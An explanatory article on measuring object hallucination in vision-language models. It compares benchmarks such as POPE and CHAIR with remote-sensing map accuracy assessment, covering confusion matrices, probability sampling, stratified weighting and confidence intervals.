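# Measuring hallucination rates in vision-language models: lessons from remote-sensing accuracy assessment

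## What is a hallucination rate, and why compare it with the accuracy of a map?

Vision-language models, such as Google's Gemini models, are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text. A user can upload a photograph and ask for a description, or ask whether it shows a particular object. Most of these models combine an image encoder, which turns the picture into numerical features, with a large language model, which writes the answer. The answers are usually fluent, but some describe things the picture does not show, such as a sink in a photograph that contains only a toilet. Researchers call this kind of error a hallucination.

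Since 2018 researchers have built many benchmarks that count such errors and report them as a rate. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 for models that read images. A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of questions asked, answers given, captions written or objects mentioned. A rate quoted without its divisor has no definite meaning.

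Researchers in remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft, have worked on a similar problem for about fifty years. They use computers to turn satellite images into maps of forest, cropland, water and so on, and they need to know how often the labels on those maps are wrong. They have developed methods for choosing which places to check, deciding what is really there, and estimating the error rate by comparing that with the map. People who build hallucination benchmarks face the same three tasks, so they may be able to use some of this experience.

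### Hallucination and omission

A hallucination is a statement in a model's answer that the input image contradicts or does not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls an object hallucination intrinsic if the object is wrong or definitely not in the image, and extrinsic if nobody could tell from the image whether the object exists. If a photograph shows a hatless woman with a closed bag, a caption that gives her a hat contains an intrinsic hallucination, and a caption that says there is a purse in the bag contains an extrinsic one.

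Some wider definitions, such as that of Chen and colleagues, also count contradictions of world knowledge. They call these factuality hallucinations and give the example of a model that mistakes the Louvre in Paris for the Egyptian pyramids. They call errors about the image itself faithfulness hallucinations, and divide these into errors about objects, attributes such as colour or shape, and the scene, including the relations between objects. The comparison with maps concerns faithfulness hallucinations, mostly those about objects, because researchers have benchmarked those longest.

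Definitions also differ in the unit they apply to. *OmniHallu* (2026) counts a whole output as hallucinated if it contains any unsupported claim, so a ten-sentence description with one invented vase scores the same as a description that is entirely invented. This is reasonable for someone who wants answers with no errors, but it is a poor way to find out how much of a typical answer to believe.

An omission is the opposite error, in which the model fails to report an object that the image shows. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is shown an image of a person holding a spoon and answers no when asked whether there is a spoon in it. The paper calls this an "omission hallucination" and uses "fabrication hallucination" for the invented sink. Most benchmark work reserves the word hallucination for inventions, with good reason. *Object Hallucination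 in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) points out that a caption is a summary and is not expected to list everything in view. It also cites research showing that visually impaired users differ in whether they prefer captions to be complete or correct. For users who prefer correctness, an invented object is the worse error.

The argument from summaries is weaker for direct questions, because a wrong "no" about the spoon is simply a mistake. But separating omissions from fabrications is still useful in practice, because a change to a model can reduce one and increase the other. Si and colleagues tested visual contrastive decoding, a technique that compares a model's outputs for the original image and a distorted copy to weaken the model's reliance on language habits. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, it reduced omissions but noticeably increased fabrications. A single "hallucination"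 figure that combined the two could have hidden that increase.

Vision-language models invent objects partly because of how they are trained. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) explains that they learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, with no explicit check against the objects, attributes and positions in the picture. The objects they invent therefore tend to be plausible ones, such as things that often appear alongside what is in the picture. The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on whether a test includes such objects.

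### Yes/no probes and open descriptions

Chen and colleagues divide the benchmarks by the kind of answer they allow. Discriminative tests restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a set of options. Generative tests let the model write freely, so a person or a program has to find the errors in the text.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known yes/no test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They drew 500 images at random from the validation set of COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs in which human annotators marked objects from 80 classes. They write that each image had to contain "more than 3" annotated objects, but *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), a re-examination of the benchmark, gives at least three, the minimum the design needs. Each image has six questions of the form "Is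 there a dog in the image?". Three are about objects the annotators marked, so the correct answer is yes, and three are about objects they did not mark, so the correct answer is no.

The present objects come straight from the annotations. For the absent ones Li and colleagues used three methods, which produce three versions of the test:

- **Random:** three objects drawn at random from all those absent from the image.
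- **Popular:** the three most frequent objects in the whole dataset that are absent from this image.
- **Adversarial:** the three absent objects that most often occur together with the objects that are present. For a desk with a laptop and a keyboard but no mouse, a question about a mouse is a likely choice.

All three versions share the same images and the same 1,500 "yes" questions, but each has its own 1,500 "no" questions. Li and colleagues designed the popular and adversarial versions after finding that, in captions from the four models they analysed, between 42 and 55 percent of the invented objects in an average image came from the ten most common COCO classes. The choice of "no" questions greatly changes the error rate, even for the same model and images. Neuhaus and Hein report that InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answered yes to 60 of the 1,500 random "no" questions (4 percent), 229 of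 the popular ones (15 percent) and 361 of the adversarial ones (24 percent).

For open descriptions the standard measure is older. Rohrbach and colleagues proposed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in 2018, when captioning models usually wrote a single sentence. It comes in two forms:

CHAIRi = invented objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

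One of their examples shows the difference. A captioning model described a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone and added that she was sitting on a bench that was not there. The caption mentions three objects (the woman, the phone and the bench), one of them invented, so CHAIRi is 1/3, or 0.33. The only caption contains an invented object, so CHAIRs is 1/1, or 1.00. A second model left out the bench and scored zero on both. CIDEr, a common measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones, scored the caption with the bench higher. Mismatches like this were part of the case for a separate measure.

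The two forms give different rates for the same text over a full test set. The best model that Rohrbach and colleagues tested on the usual COCO test split had an invented object in 7.4 percent of its captions, while 5.4 percent of the objects it mentioned were invented. The gap widens as captions get longer. If each mention independently has a 5 percent chance of being invented, a caption with three mentions has a 14 percent chance of containing at least one invention, and a caption with twenty has a 64 percent chance, although the rate per mention is still 5 percent. This matters because CHAIR is still used on much longer texts. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, the word fragments in which models write.

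Computing CHAIR requires turning free text into a list of objects. Rohrbach and colleagues used a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person, and handled two-word names separately, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. They considered only the 80 COCO classes, which do not include lamps, so an invented lamp is not counted. CHAIR also does not penalize omissions, so a model can lower its score by saying less. For that reason, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions.

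### The confusion matrix

Recall is one of several measures that come from a single table, the confusion matrix, which crosses a system's labels with the reference labels (the labels that the scorer treats as correct). Remote sensing also calls it the error matrix. Suppose that a model answers 200 yes/no probes, half about present objects and half about absent ones, with these invented results:

| | Object present | Object absent | Total |
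|---|---|---|---|
| **Model answers yes** | 90 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false positives, FP) | 110 |
| **Model answers no** | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 80 (true negatives, TN) | 90 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The 20 false positives are the hallucinations and the 10 false negatives are the omissions. The usual measures are ratios of such counts. The last column gives their remote-sensing equivalents, using the terminology of *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), the current guidelines of the international committee that coordinates Earth-observing satellites.

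| Measure | Calculation | Value | Name in remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all = 170 ÷ 200 | 85.0% | Overall accuracy |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) = 90 ÷ 110 | 81.8% | User's accuracy of "present" |
| 1 − precision | FP ÷ (TP + FP) = 20 ÷ 110 | 18.2% | Commission error of "present" |
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) = 90 ÷ 100 | 90.0% | Producer's accuracy of "present" |
| 1 − recall | FN ÷ (TP + FN) = 10 ÷ 100 | 10.0% | Omission error of "present" |
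| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) = 80 ÷ 100 | 80.0% | Producer's accuracy of "absent" |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (TN + FP) = 20 ÷ 100 | 20.0% | Omission error of "absent" |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 85.7% | F1 |

Remote sensing has two accuracy measures, named after the people who need them. User's accuracy tells someone standing at a spot marked as forest how often such spots really are forest. Producer's accuracy tells the person who made the map how much of the real forest it captured. Similarly, someone who has just read a model's answer "yes, there is a dog" needs the precision, while a developer who wants to know how often the model reports a dog when none is present needs the false positive rate.

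F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is the main score in POPE. It ignores true negatives and gives the two kinds of error equal weight. Tyukavina and colleagues object to relying on it because of the equal weighting, since how much each error matters depends on what the map is for. They ask map makers always to publish user's and producer's accuracy as well. The objection applies at least as strongly to F1 as a measure of hallucination, because a model can raise its F1 by omitting less, even if it invents just as much.

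The 20 hallucinations in the example give three different rates: 10 percent of all questions, 20 percent of the questions about absent objects, and 18.2 percent of the "yes" answers. The second is the false positive rate, and the third corresponds to commission error. Both count things wrongly reported as present, but they divide that count by different totals.

CHAIRi is also a commission error, since it divides the invented objects by all the objects the model reported. It can be much higher than the false positive rate, as the caption with the bench shows. If the woman and the phone were the only COCO objects in the photograph, 78 of the 80 classes were absent and the caption invented one of them. The false positive rate is therefore 1/78, or about 1.3 percent, while CHAIRi is 1/3, or about 33 percent. A CHAIR score and a false positive rate from POPE measure different things, so they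 are not directly comparable.

### How remote sensing checks a map

A land cover map gives every pixel a label such as forest, cropland or water. A map of the world's land with pixels 30 metres wide has more than a hundred billion pixels. Nobody can check them all, so validators choose a sample of places, find out what is there, compare that with the map and estimate the whole map's accuracy. Tyukavina and colleagues regard a map without such a check as an untested hypothesis, and advise mapping projects to set aside at least 30 percent of their budget for validation.

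They divide the work into three parts. The sampling design is the rule for choosing the places. They recommend a probability sample, in which every pixel has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The response design is the rule for assigning each place a reference label and deciding whether the map agrees with it. The label may come from a field visit, but often an interpreter assigns it from a sharper image. The analysis estimates accuracy from these comparisons, using formulas that suit the sampling design, and includes a statement of uncertainty.

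Hallucination benchmarks have the same three parts, though they usually don't name them. In POPE, the sampling design is the random draw of 500 images and the three methods of picking absent objects. The response design is the COCO annotations and a rule for recognising "yes" or "no" in the model's reply. The analysis is the calculation of F1 and the other scores. In CHAIR, the response design is the most difficult part. For instance, COCO's annotators marked dining tables, but people writing captions also use "table" for coffee tables and side tables. Rohrbach and colleagues therefore counted an object as present if it appeared in either the annotations or the human captions for the image. When they used only one of these sources, the measured hallucination rate rose, and the additional "hallucinations" were often correct descriptions.

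The remote-sensing procedure took decades to settle. Stehman and Foody, in *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products* (2019), found error matrices for crop maps as early as 1970, although a standard textbook dates the start of the field to about 1975. In a 1975 study, people with no experience of radar images tried to name the land cover at 32 places in Florida, and the author simply reported the share they got right. In 1979 Hay proposed sampling each map class separately, with at least 50 cases per class, a rule that many still follow. In 1982 Card showed the value of estimating the area of a class from the reference labels, and in 1991 Congalton brought the methods together in an influential review. The division into three parts goes back to Stehman and Czaplewski in 1998, by which time the field was giving its sampling a formal statistical basis. The field also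 adopted and later rejected the kappa coefficient, which is meant to subtract agreement due to chance. The satellite committee published its first validation guidelines in 2006 and replaced them in 2025. Some early faults persist, and Stehman and Foody still find papers that give no margin of error or do not explain how the sample was chosen.

### How far the comparison holds

The two fields are most alike in their basic task. A classifier of satellite images and a vision-language model both take an image and produce a label, or a statement that a scorer can reduce to one, and the same kind of confusion matrix describes the errors of both. The reference labels in both fields are also imperfect. Tyukavina and colleagues avoid the term "ground truth" because all reference data contain errors, even data from field visits. Papers on hallucination use the term freely, although Neuhaus and Hein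 found wrong answers in POPE's answer key. The two fields have also begun to work with the same images, because vision-language models now describe satellite images and, as *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* documents, hallucinate about them.

Free text fits the scheme less well because a caption can use any word in the language, whereas a map has a legend, a fixed list of classes that should cover everything and not overlap. CHAIR addresses this by using COCO's 80 classes as a legend, but it ignores anything outside them.

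The two fields differ more deeply in what they test. A map is a finished product with fixed labels, whereas a model produces new text each time it is used, and that text can change with the wording of the request. Tyukavina and colleagues do not accept testing the classifier that made a map as a substitute for validating the map itself. A hallucination benchmark looks more like a test of the classifier. The counterpart of a map would be a fixed batch of output, such as the captions a model has already written for a million photographs in an online shop. Map validation methods would apply to that batch almost unchanged.

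The most serious doubt about the comparison concerns the population, the full set of cases that an estimate is supposed to describe. A map has a finite list of pixels, so a probability sample of them supports a conclusion about the whole map, however its errors are distributed. There is no such list of the images and questions that people might put to a model. A benchmark can define a finite population. POPE's 500 images and COCO's 80 classes, for example, make 40,000 image-object pairs, each with a reference label, and a random sample of those pairs would support a conclusion about all 40,000. Extending the result to a user's holiday pictures or a hospital's X-rays requires assuming that the model errs about as often on them as on COCO, and sampling theory cannot justify that assumption.

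## Which images and questions should be tested?

InternVL2.5-26B answers 4 percent of POPE's random "no" questions incorrectly and 24 percent of its adversarial ones. Both error rates are correct, but they describe different sets of questions. Benchmark builders therefore have to decide which images and questions the rate should describe, then choose test cases that represent them. Remote sensing has a strict rule for choosing test cases and formulas that go with it.

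### Why validators draw places at random

*Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) calls using a probability sample its most critical recommendation. Such a sample requires a known, nonzero chance of selection. Using a random number generator to pick from the list of pixels meets both conditions. Visiting only places close to a road does not, because remote places have no chance of selection. Checking only uniform areas, such as the middle of large forests, fails for the same reason. An elaborate procedure, such as one that discards points lying too close together, also fails if nobody works out how it changes the chances of selection.

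The validator weights each sampled pixel by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a pixel with a 1 in 1,000 chance stands for 1,000 pixels in the estimate. With these weights, the estimated error rate is correct on average over all the samples that the draw could have produced. Statisticians call this design-based inference. Because it relies on how the sample was drawn, the validator needs no theory of where the map is wrong. This should appeal to hallucination researchers, who have only partial theories of when models describe objects that aren't in the image.

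Stehman and Foody call it a myth that a sample must look like the population in miniature, which is what people often mean by "representative." A sample may contain a much larger share of wetlands than the population does, as long as the validator knows how much larger and corrects for it. It also doesn't need to cover a large share of the population. If a validator expects an accuracy of about 80 percent and wants a margin of error of 5 points, the usual formula gives 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05², or 246 places, whether the map shows a county or a continent.

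Only the random version of POPE, one of three, meets the two conditions. If 75 of the 80 COCO classes are absent from a photograph, this version draws three of the 75 at random, so each has a 3 in 75 chance of becoming a question. The 4 percent is therefore an estimate for all the absent COCO objects one could ask about in such photographs. The popular and adversarial versions take the top three objects from a ranking, so the other 72 have no chance of becoming questions. Their rates apply only to the kind of question the ranking selects. No version covers sparse scenes, because Li and colleagues left out images with fewer than three marked objects.

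### Weighting an unbalanced sample

Stehman and Foody ask that every accuracy assessment be "map relevant", meaning that its figures should reflect the actual make-up of the mapped region. Their example is a two-class map showing change and no change in a region where roughly 3 to 5 percent of the land has changed. If the error matrix shows about half the area as changed, the assessment is not map relevant. This usually happens because the validator sampled equal numbers from both classes, for good reasons, and then calculated accuracy from the raw counts.

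The share of changed cases in a test can have a large effect on measured accuracy. In a region where 4 percent of the land has changed, a useless map that shows no change anywhere is right for 96 percent of the land. The same map would score only 50 percent in an error matrix where half the cases have changed. The 96 percent makes the map look better than it is, but it is the true share of land labeled correctly, while the 50 percent does not describe any real place.

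The remedy is to keep the unequal sample and weight it. A part of the population that the validator samples separately is called a stratum. For each stratum h, let W be its share of the population, p the error rate found in its sample and n the number of cases tested. Then:

estimated rate = sum over strata of W × p

standard error = square root of the sum over strata of W² × p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)

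The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value because of random sampling. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent margin of error.

Suppose that 90 percent of the requests to a vision-language model are routine and 10 percent are hard, for example because the picture is blurred or the question assumes something false. A tester draws 500 requests at random from each group and counts the answers that contain a hallucination:

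| | Share of use | Answers tested | With a hallucination | Rate per answer | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | 90% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 1.8% |
| **Hard** | 10% | 500 | 150 | 30% | 3.0% |
| **Together** | 100% | 1,000 | 160 | 16% (pooled) | 4.8% (weighted) |

The pooled estimate is 16 percent, which would be correct only if half of all requests were hard. The weighted estimate is 4.8 percent, with a standard error of √(0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 499 + 0.1² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 499), or 0.6 points, and a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The pooled estimate is more than three times the weighted one, and testing more cases in the same proportions would not bring it down.

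### How many cases each stratum needs

The tester could have divided the 1,000 cases differently. Stehman and Foody describe three options. Equal allocation takes the same number from each stratum. Proportional allocation follows the strata's shares of the population. Optimal allocation minimizes the standard error of one chosen figure by taking more cases from strata that are large or have mixed results. If the rates stay at 2 and 30 percent, the margins of error are:

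| Allocation | Routine cases | Hard cases | Margin, overall rate | Margin, hard cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | 500 | 500 | ±1.2 points | ±4.0 points |
| **Proportional** | 900 | 100 | ±1.2 points | ±9.0 points |
| **Optimal for the overall rate** | 733 | 267 | ±1.1 points | ±5.5 points |

Moving from equal to proportional allocation hardly changes the overall margin of error, but it more than doubles the margin for hard cases. A tester who wants both figures can therefore oversample hard cases here with almost no loss of overall precision. Oversampling becomes essential as hard cases get rarer. If they made up 1 percent of use, a proportional sample of 1,000 would contain ten of them, too few to say much about how the model handles them. Map makers oversample deforestation and burned land for the same reason.

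Oversampling the rare class leaves fewer cases for the large class, so a few errors found there can change the results substantially. Suppose a map shows 2 percent of a region as deforested and 98 percent as stable, and a validator checks 300 places in each class. In the deforested class, 270 places really are deforested, which represents 1.8 percent of the region. In the stable class, the validator finds three deforested places that the map missed. Those three represent 3/300 of 98 percent of the region, or about 1 percent. The estimated deforestation is therefore 2.8 percent of the region, and three places out of 600 account for more than a third of it. Without those three places, the estimated share of deforestation that the map detected would rise from 65 percent to 100 percent.

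*Mitigating the Effects of Omission Errors on Area and Area Change Estimates* (Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by adding a buffer, an extra stratum around the mapped deforestation. Missed deforestation often lies close to mapped deforestation, and omissions found inside the buffer carry a small weight because the buffer is small. The method helps only if most omissions fall inside the buffer.

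In the model example, the routine requests correspond to the stable forest. One more hallucination among them would raise the estimated rate of 4.8 percent by 0.18 points, while one more among the hard cases would raise it by only 0.02. The routine stratum also contributes 88 percent of the variance (the square of the standard error), even though its hallucination rate is low. A benchmark builder who tests only hard cases because the model does well on routine ones therefore leaves out the requests that most affect the overall rate. The equivalent of a buffer would be a separate stratum for requests that look routine but share some feature with known failures, such as a desk without its usual mouse.

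### What SHEEP's three samples describe

Few hallucination datasets allow a direct comparison of selection methods. One that does is SHEEP, which Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, built for testing programs that detect hallucinations. It has 20,000 responses to questions about images, in English, French, Italian and Chinese, and three annotators marked the hallucinated passages in each. Mickus and colleagues chose the responses in three ways:

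- **Random:** for each language, 460 responses drawn at random from the output of each of five models.
- **Preselected:** for each language, 2,300 responses chosen with the help of a judge, Google's Gemma 3 model, which first labelled all the output. Mickus and colleagues kept everything it labelled as misread text or a wrong count, which were rare, and filled up the set with other labels, aiming for a balance between invented and misdescribed content.
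- **Human-written:** 400 responses per language in which people imitated a model's style and inserted a mistake on purpose. They wrote 100 in each language and translated them into the other three.

The hallucination rates follow from the results of a contest on this dataset, which Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, describe. They include a trivial detector that never marks anything. It earns a full point on a response if no annotator marked anything either, and otherwise nothing, so its score equals the share of responses without a marked hallucination. Subtracting that score from 100 percent gives the share of test responses in which at least one annotator marked a hallucination:

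| Selection | English | French | Italian | Chinese | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 70% | 67% | 69% | 52% | 65% |
| **Preselected** | 84% | 84% | 83% | 74% | 81% |
| **Human-written** | 99% | 97% | 98% | 95% | 97% |

These rates count a response as hallucinated if even one annotator objects, so a majority rule would lower them. The rates differ between rows because the examples were selected differently. Every response in the human-written set contains a deliberate mistake, so the 97 percent measures how often annotators noticed the mistake or accepted it as one, not how often any model hallucinates.

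The random row is a fair sample of the pool it came from, but Mickus and colleagues took their questions from two unusual datasets. HaloQuest is designed to provoke hallucinations, with confusing images and questions about things that are not there. VISaGE contains pictures of objects with odd features, such as three-legged cats. The 65 percent therefore describes how five models, weighted equally, respond to trick questions and strange pictures, and random selection does not make it representative of ordinary use.

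Hallucination rates are even harder to interpret when a test set mixes random and preselected responses. *SKstars at SHROOM* (Athar, Ahsan and Jung, 2026) reports that 74.7 percent of the English training responses contain a marked hallucination. That set consists of 1,918 random and 1,881 preselected responses, so the figure would have been different if the organizers had combined them in other proportions. The pooled 16 percent in the earlier example depends on its mix in the same way.

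With a small change, the preselected set could have supported an estimate for the whole pool. The judge labelled every response, just as a map labels every pixel, so its labels could serve as strata of known size. Researchers could then sample at random within each label, oversample the rare labels and weight the results. An unreliable judge would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it, because the annotators' labels determine what counts as a hallucination. The sample would need many responses that the judge labelled clean. In the random set, Mickus and colleagues found that the judge missed many hallucinations that annotators marked. Those misses are omission errors in a stratum that may be large, so each would receive a large weight.

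### What RSHallu's questions describe

*RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a hallucination benchmark for remote sensing, raises the same issue. It contains 2,023 question-answer pairs about satellite and aerial images. Slightly fewer than half come from RSIEval, an existing expert-made dataset. Three experts wrote the other 1,080, using images from RSIEval and three more collections. They included misleading questions, such as where the ship is in an image without ships. They also included questions whose correct answer is negative, because models tend to say yes.

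Experts scored seven models by judging 300 randomly chosen pairs for each. An answer without hallucinations earned one point, a hallucinated answer earned none, and an answer the experts could not decide on, often because the image was too coarse, earned half a point. The average scores ranged from 36 percent for LHRS-Bot, a model built for satellite images, to 69 percent for the general-purpose mPLUG-Owl3. Because the 300 pairs were drawn at random, each average estimates the model's score on all 2,023 pairs to within about 5 percentage points.

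A random draw of 300 pairs supports weaker conclusions about the separate kinds of hallucination. The automated scores for questions on image attributes, such as resolution, are all multiples of 1/144, which implies that the benchmark has 144 such questions. The draw would contain about 21 of them, and the margin of error on 21 answers can exceed 20 percentage points. Dividing the 300 pairs equally among the five kinds of question would have given 60 of each.

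The averages also don't measure how often these models mislead an analyst at work. The experts wrote their questions to be difficult and didn't draw them from a record of what analysts ask. Zhou and colleagues think that most questions in real use are probably straightforward. They had good reason to include misleading questions, since users without training do ask about things that are not there. If they also published separate rates for misleading and straightforward questions, a weather service that knew its own mix of questions could weight the two rates to better estimate its overall rate. It would still have to assume that its misleading questions are about as hard as the experts' questions.

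### When there is no list of prompts

Drawing a random sample requires a list to draw from, which statisticians call a sampling frame. No such list exists for future prompts. This is a serious objection to using probability samples here, but it is stronger for some people than for others.

A company that runs a model on its own servers has a list of the requests it received last month. It can draw a random sample of them, have people check the answers, and estimate that month's hallucination rate with a margin of error. It can also have a classifier sort the requests into types and use these as strata. Some requests will be missing because users opted out of storage or deleted their conversations. Map validators have a similar problem when clouds hide part of a region in every reference image. Olofsson and colleagues advise reporting how much of the sample was lost. When the missing part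 is large, they write, only subjective judgment can settle how well the rest represents the whole. Logs also describe only past use, contain private photographs that annotators would have to look at, and do not exist in one place for models that people run on their own computers. Outside researchers can rarely use them.

Outsiders can instead declare a target population and sample from that. It might be all the photographs posted under an open licence on one website in 2026, each combined with the same ten questions. The resulting rate would be valid only for that population. Map makers limit their claims in the same way when they draw a boundary around a region, and a narrow statement with a known margin of error is more useful than a broad one without any. Tyukavina and colleagues warn users of global maps that accuracy varies from place to place, and encourage them to run their own assessment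 for the area they care about. Similarly, a hospital or an online shop could test a model on a few hundred of its own images, drawn at random.

The third option is to give up the design-based argument. Stehman and Foody write that an assessment without a probability sample needs model-based or Bayesian inference. In model-based inference, a researcher fits a statistical model of the errors and applies it to the mix of cases expected in use. The model might, for example, predict the chance of a hallucination from the type of question, the number of objects in view and whether the object asked about usually appears in such scenes. The test cases no longer have to be selected at random, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the model. If the model omits an important feature, such as image quality, the estimate can be wrong by an amount that no margin of error shows.

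Even a simple version has an uncertainty that map validators don't face. They know each stratum's share exactly because they can count the pixels in each class, but the share of hard requests in the worked example was assumed. If that share could be anywhere between 5 and 20 percent, the estimated rate could be anywhere between 3.4 and 7.6 percent, a wider range than the margin of 1.2 points on either side of 4.8. Testing more cases would not narrow that range. For a public benchmark, a modest study of what people actually ask could improve the estimate more than another thousand test questions.

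### What a deliberately hard test is good for

Hard benchmarks are still the most efficient way to collect errors. In the worked example, 500 hard cases produced 150 hallucinations, compared with ten from 500 routine cases. A single verified failure also proves that the failure can happen, whatever the sampling design. That may be reason enough to act for a medical device or a navigation aid for blind users.

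*DASH* (2025), by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, takes this approach furthest, with an automatic search for kinds of image that lead a model to report an absent object. In one variant, a language model proposes scenes that might cause the mistake. In another, an optimization procedure adjusts a generated picture until the vision-language model reports the object but a separate object detector does not. The program then searches a huge web collection for similar real photographs, keeps those in which the model again reports the object and the detector does not, and groups them into clusters. For three models and 380 kinds of object, it found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images.

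That shows that the errors are systematic rather than isolated. But 950,000 is a count, not a rate. The search was designed to find failures and kept only the images that produced them, so dividing by the number of images kept would give 100 percent, and dividing by the size of the web collection would treat every untested image as a success. The count can serve as a minimum, provided that the detector was right about the absent objects.

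Hard benchmarks can often rank models too, and most people use them for this. The ranking carries over to ordinary use if the models that do better on hard cases also do better on routine ones, which is plausible but not guaranteed. Suppose model A hallucinates in 1 percent of routine answers and 40 percent of hard ones, while model B hallucinates in 3 percent of routine answers and 30 percent of hard ones. B does better on a hard benchmark, but if 90 percent of use is routine, A has the lower overall rate, 4.9 percent against 5.7 percent.

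The SHROOM-Visions contest gives some evidence on how stable rankings are, although it ranked hallucination detectors, not the models that hallucinate. Vázquez and colleagues compared the teams' rankings on SHEEP's three sets of responses, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Depending on the language and the score, the correlation with the ranking on the human-written responses was 0.86 to 0.97 for the preselected responses and 0.58 to 0.91 for the random ones. The rankings changed less than the scores, but some teams moved many places. In English, on the contest's basic correlation score, the team L1cache came fifth on the random responses and 21st on the human-written ones. Its detector reads only the text and has a step for leaving responses without hallucinations unmarked, which probably helped it on the random set, where 30 percent of the responses had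 nothing to mark.

Comparisons between models also become unfair when benchmark builders select cases using one model's failures. If the DASH search kept images because one model got them wrong, that model must score badly on them, while a rival that fails on different images may look good. A fair comparison needs cases chosen without reference to either model, or with an equal search against both. Developers can also use the clusters to decide where to sample more heavily, as map makers do with a burned-area map. They would treat images resembling a known cluster as one stratum and all other images as another, sample from both, and weight each stratum by how often such images appear in their logs.

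## When is a difference between two models larger than the noise?

Two models with the same hallucination rate will usually get different scores on a test, because each does slightly better or worse by chance on the questions drawn. A benchmark table should therefore show how large a difference chance alone can produce, but few do. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review in which only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

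### The margin of error of a single rate

For a measured rate p from n independent cases, the usual formula is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95 percent confidence interval is p plus or minus the margin of error. If the tester repeated the draw many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true rate. InternVL2.5-26B hallucinated on 60 of the 1,500 random "no" questions in POPE, a rate of 4.0 percent, plus or minus 1.0 point if the questions are independent. The interval covers only the noise from drawing questions, not mistakes in the answer key or by an automatic judge, which a larger sample does not reduce.

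The formula uses the normal approximation, which assumes that estimates scatter around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve. This works well when a test contains plenty of both right and wrong answers, but it fails in small samples and for rates near zero. If a test finds no hallucinations, p and the standard error are both 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0. A model with a true rate of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing no hallucinations in 100 cases, so its "95 percent" interval misses the true rate at least 37 percent of the time.

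Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured the problem by simulating thousands of tests with known true rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions per test, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The paper recommends a simple Bayesian interval or Wilson's 1927 interval. Wilson's interval includes every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate. It calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the measured one, so its width is never zero. For the ten hallucinations in 500 routine answers in the earlier example, Wilson's interval runs from 1.1 to 3.6 percent, while the usual formula gives 0.8 to 3.2 percent.

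When a test finds no hallucinations in n independent cases, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no hallucinations if the true rate is p, to 5 percent and solving for p. A model with no hallucinations in 300 cases could therefore still have a rate of about 1 percent. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day would produce 10,000 hallucinations. A tester who wants to rule out rates above 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 cases with no hallucinations.

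### Six questions about one photograph

All these calculations assume independent cases. In POPE, six questions share each photograph, and a dark or cluttered one can lead a model to err on several of them. A further error on the same photograph then adds less information than an error on a new one would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

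design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions per image, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on the same image. ρ is 0 if sharing an image makes no difference, and 1 if a model always gets all six questions about an image right or all six wrong.

With m = 6 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, so the 3,000 questions in one version of POPE give the same precision as 2,000 independent questions. For a model with 90 percent accuracy, the standard error rises from 0.55 to 0.67 percentage points and the margin of error from 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

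The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and ρ varies greatly between benchmarks. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured a ρ of about 0.74 for a small model on maths problems generated from shared templates, and about 0.04 for a typical system on programming tasks from shared code repositories. On POPE, these values would give margins of 2.3 and 1.2 points. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from ten templates instead of 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points. The intervals from the usual formula stayed the same width and contained the target score only 51 percent of the time.

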